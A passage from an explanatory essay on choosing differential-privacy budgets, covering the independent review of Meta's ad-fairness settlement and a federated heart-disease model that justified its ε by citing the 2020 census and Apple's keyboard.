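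The settlement required an outside reviewer, and Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variance for every ad in the reporting period, and its totals matched Meta's exactly. This shows that Meta's arithmetic was correct, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied. It also tested Meta's method on artificial data, though Imana and colleagues note that it had no direct access to Meta's internal data and placed no test ads. Similarly, a reviewer who checked a hospital's ε from a summary of its training settings could confirm the calculation but not the accuracy of the summary.

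Differential privacy complicated the settlement. Meta does not store its users' race, so it estimates it from surnames and zip codes, then adds noise to the group totals to keep anyone from learning an individual's estimated race. The noise can change whether an ad passes. If many ads are just above the 10% limit and few are just below it, the noise moves more ads into compliance than out of it. Meta also replaces negative counts with zero, as the Census Bureau did, which can lower the variance of ads with few views. Guidehouse examined both effects and concluded that neither had changed the outcome in 2024.

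It is unclear who knew how much noise was in Meta's figures. According to Guidehouse, the January 2023 agreement defines the privacy parameters. Imana and colleagues write that Meta gave ε neither in its documentation nor to the reviewer. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If outsiders didn't know ε, Meta could blame the noise for any difference between its figures and theirs. Imana and colleagues recommend that future settlements require a certificate that the company has applied differential privacy correctly. A privacy rule for AI training would need such a certificate even more than the Meta settlement did, because outsiders can at least estimate the variance in Meta's figures by buying ads.

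Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to US ads for jobs and credit, which the settlement did not require. This was probably good for people looking for work, but a value of ε can also be extended beyond the case it was chosen for, with less reason.

### From the census to a heart-disease model

Medical researchers have already drawn on the Census Bureau's ε. Tertulino and Alencar (2026), in *A robust framework for secure cardiovascular risk prediction*, trained a small model to predict heart disease across five simulated hospitals with 30,000 artificial patients. Each hospital trained on its own records with DP-SGD and shared only its updates. The privacy guarantee was ε ≈ 13.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, with one record as the privacy unit. The noise lowered the model's F1 score from 0.84 to 0.78. F1 combines the share of high-risk patients the model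 finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

To justify the value, Tertulino and Alencar cite Apple's phone keyboard, with an ε of about 8, and the 2020 census, with 17.14. They call the range from 10 to 15 a widely accepted "sweet spot", though at least one expert Dibia and colleagues interviewed would reject it.

The census is a poor precedent for a hospital because the Census Bureau set its privacy budget mainly to make the data accurate enough for drawing voting districts. That budget doesn't show how much privacy risk a heart patient should accept. The figure of 17.14 is also only part of the total budget of 19.61.

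The comparison also mixes two values of δ. An ε of 13.4 looks clearly stronger than 17.14, but the Bureau used δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Its ρ for these tables was 2.56, and at the heart study's δ the conversion formula gives

ε = 2.56 + 2√(2.56 × 11.51) = 13.4

On equal terms, the two guarantees are therefore about the same, and the apparent margin comes from the choice of δ.

Some of the simulated patients would have had much less protection than an ε of 13.4 provides. Tertulino and Alencar calculated ε for a hospital with 6,000 patients, the average size, but the smallest of the five, a geriatric centre, had 1,270. Every hospital trained on 32 patients at a time, so a patient at the smallest had a 2.5% chance of being in each batch, compared with 0.5% at a hospital of average size. A standard approximation for DP-SGD gives an ε of about 11 at the average size and about 30 at the smallest hospital. If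 a rule had capped ε at 15, a calculation based on the average size would have missed the smallest hospital's breach.

The data were artificial, so no real patient was at risk. Tertulino and Alencar also published the noise multiplier, batch size and number of updates that outsiders need to check their figure of 13.4. But a hospital with real patients could now cite that figure as the accepted value for medical AI, and another hospital could then cite the first, without either having to ask what an attacker could learn about a patient. A public register of past values could make this easier if its entries omitted the reasons for choosing each value.

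A regulator that set ε = 3 for hospital models should expect developers of chatbots and advertising systems to cite that limit too. It could discourage this by publishing its reasoning with the number, including the largest increase in an attacker's odds it would accept and why it thought the medical benefit was worth that risk. A developer who used the same limit for another purpose would then have to explain why the same tradeoff was fair to the people in its own data.
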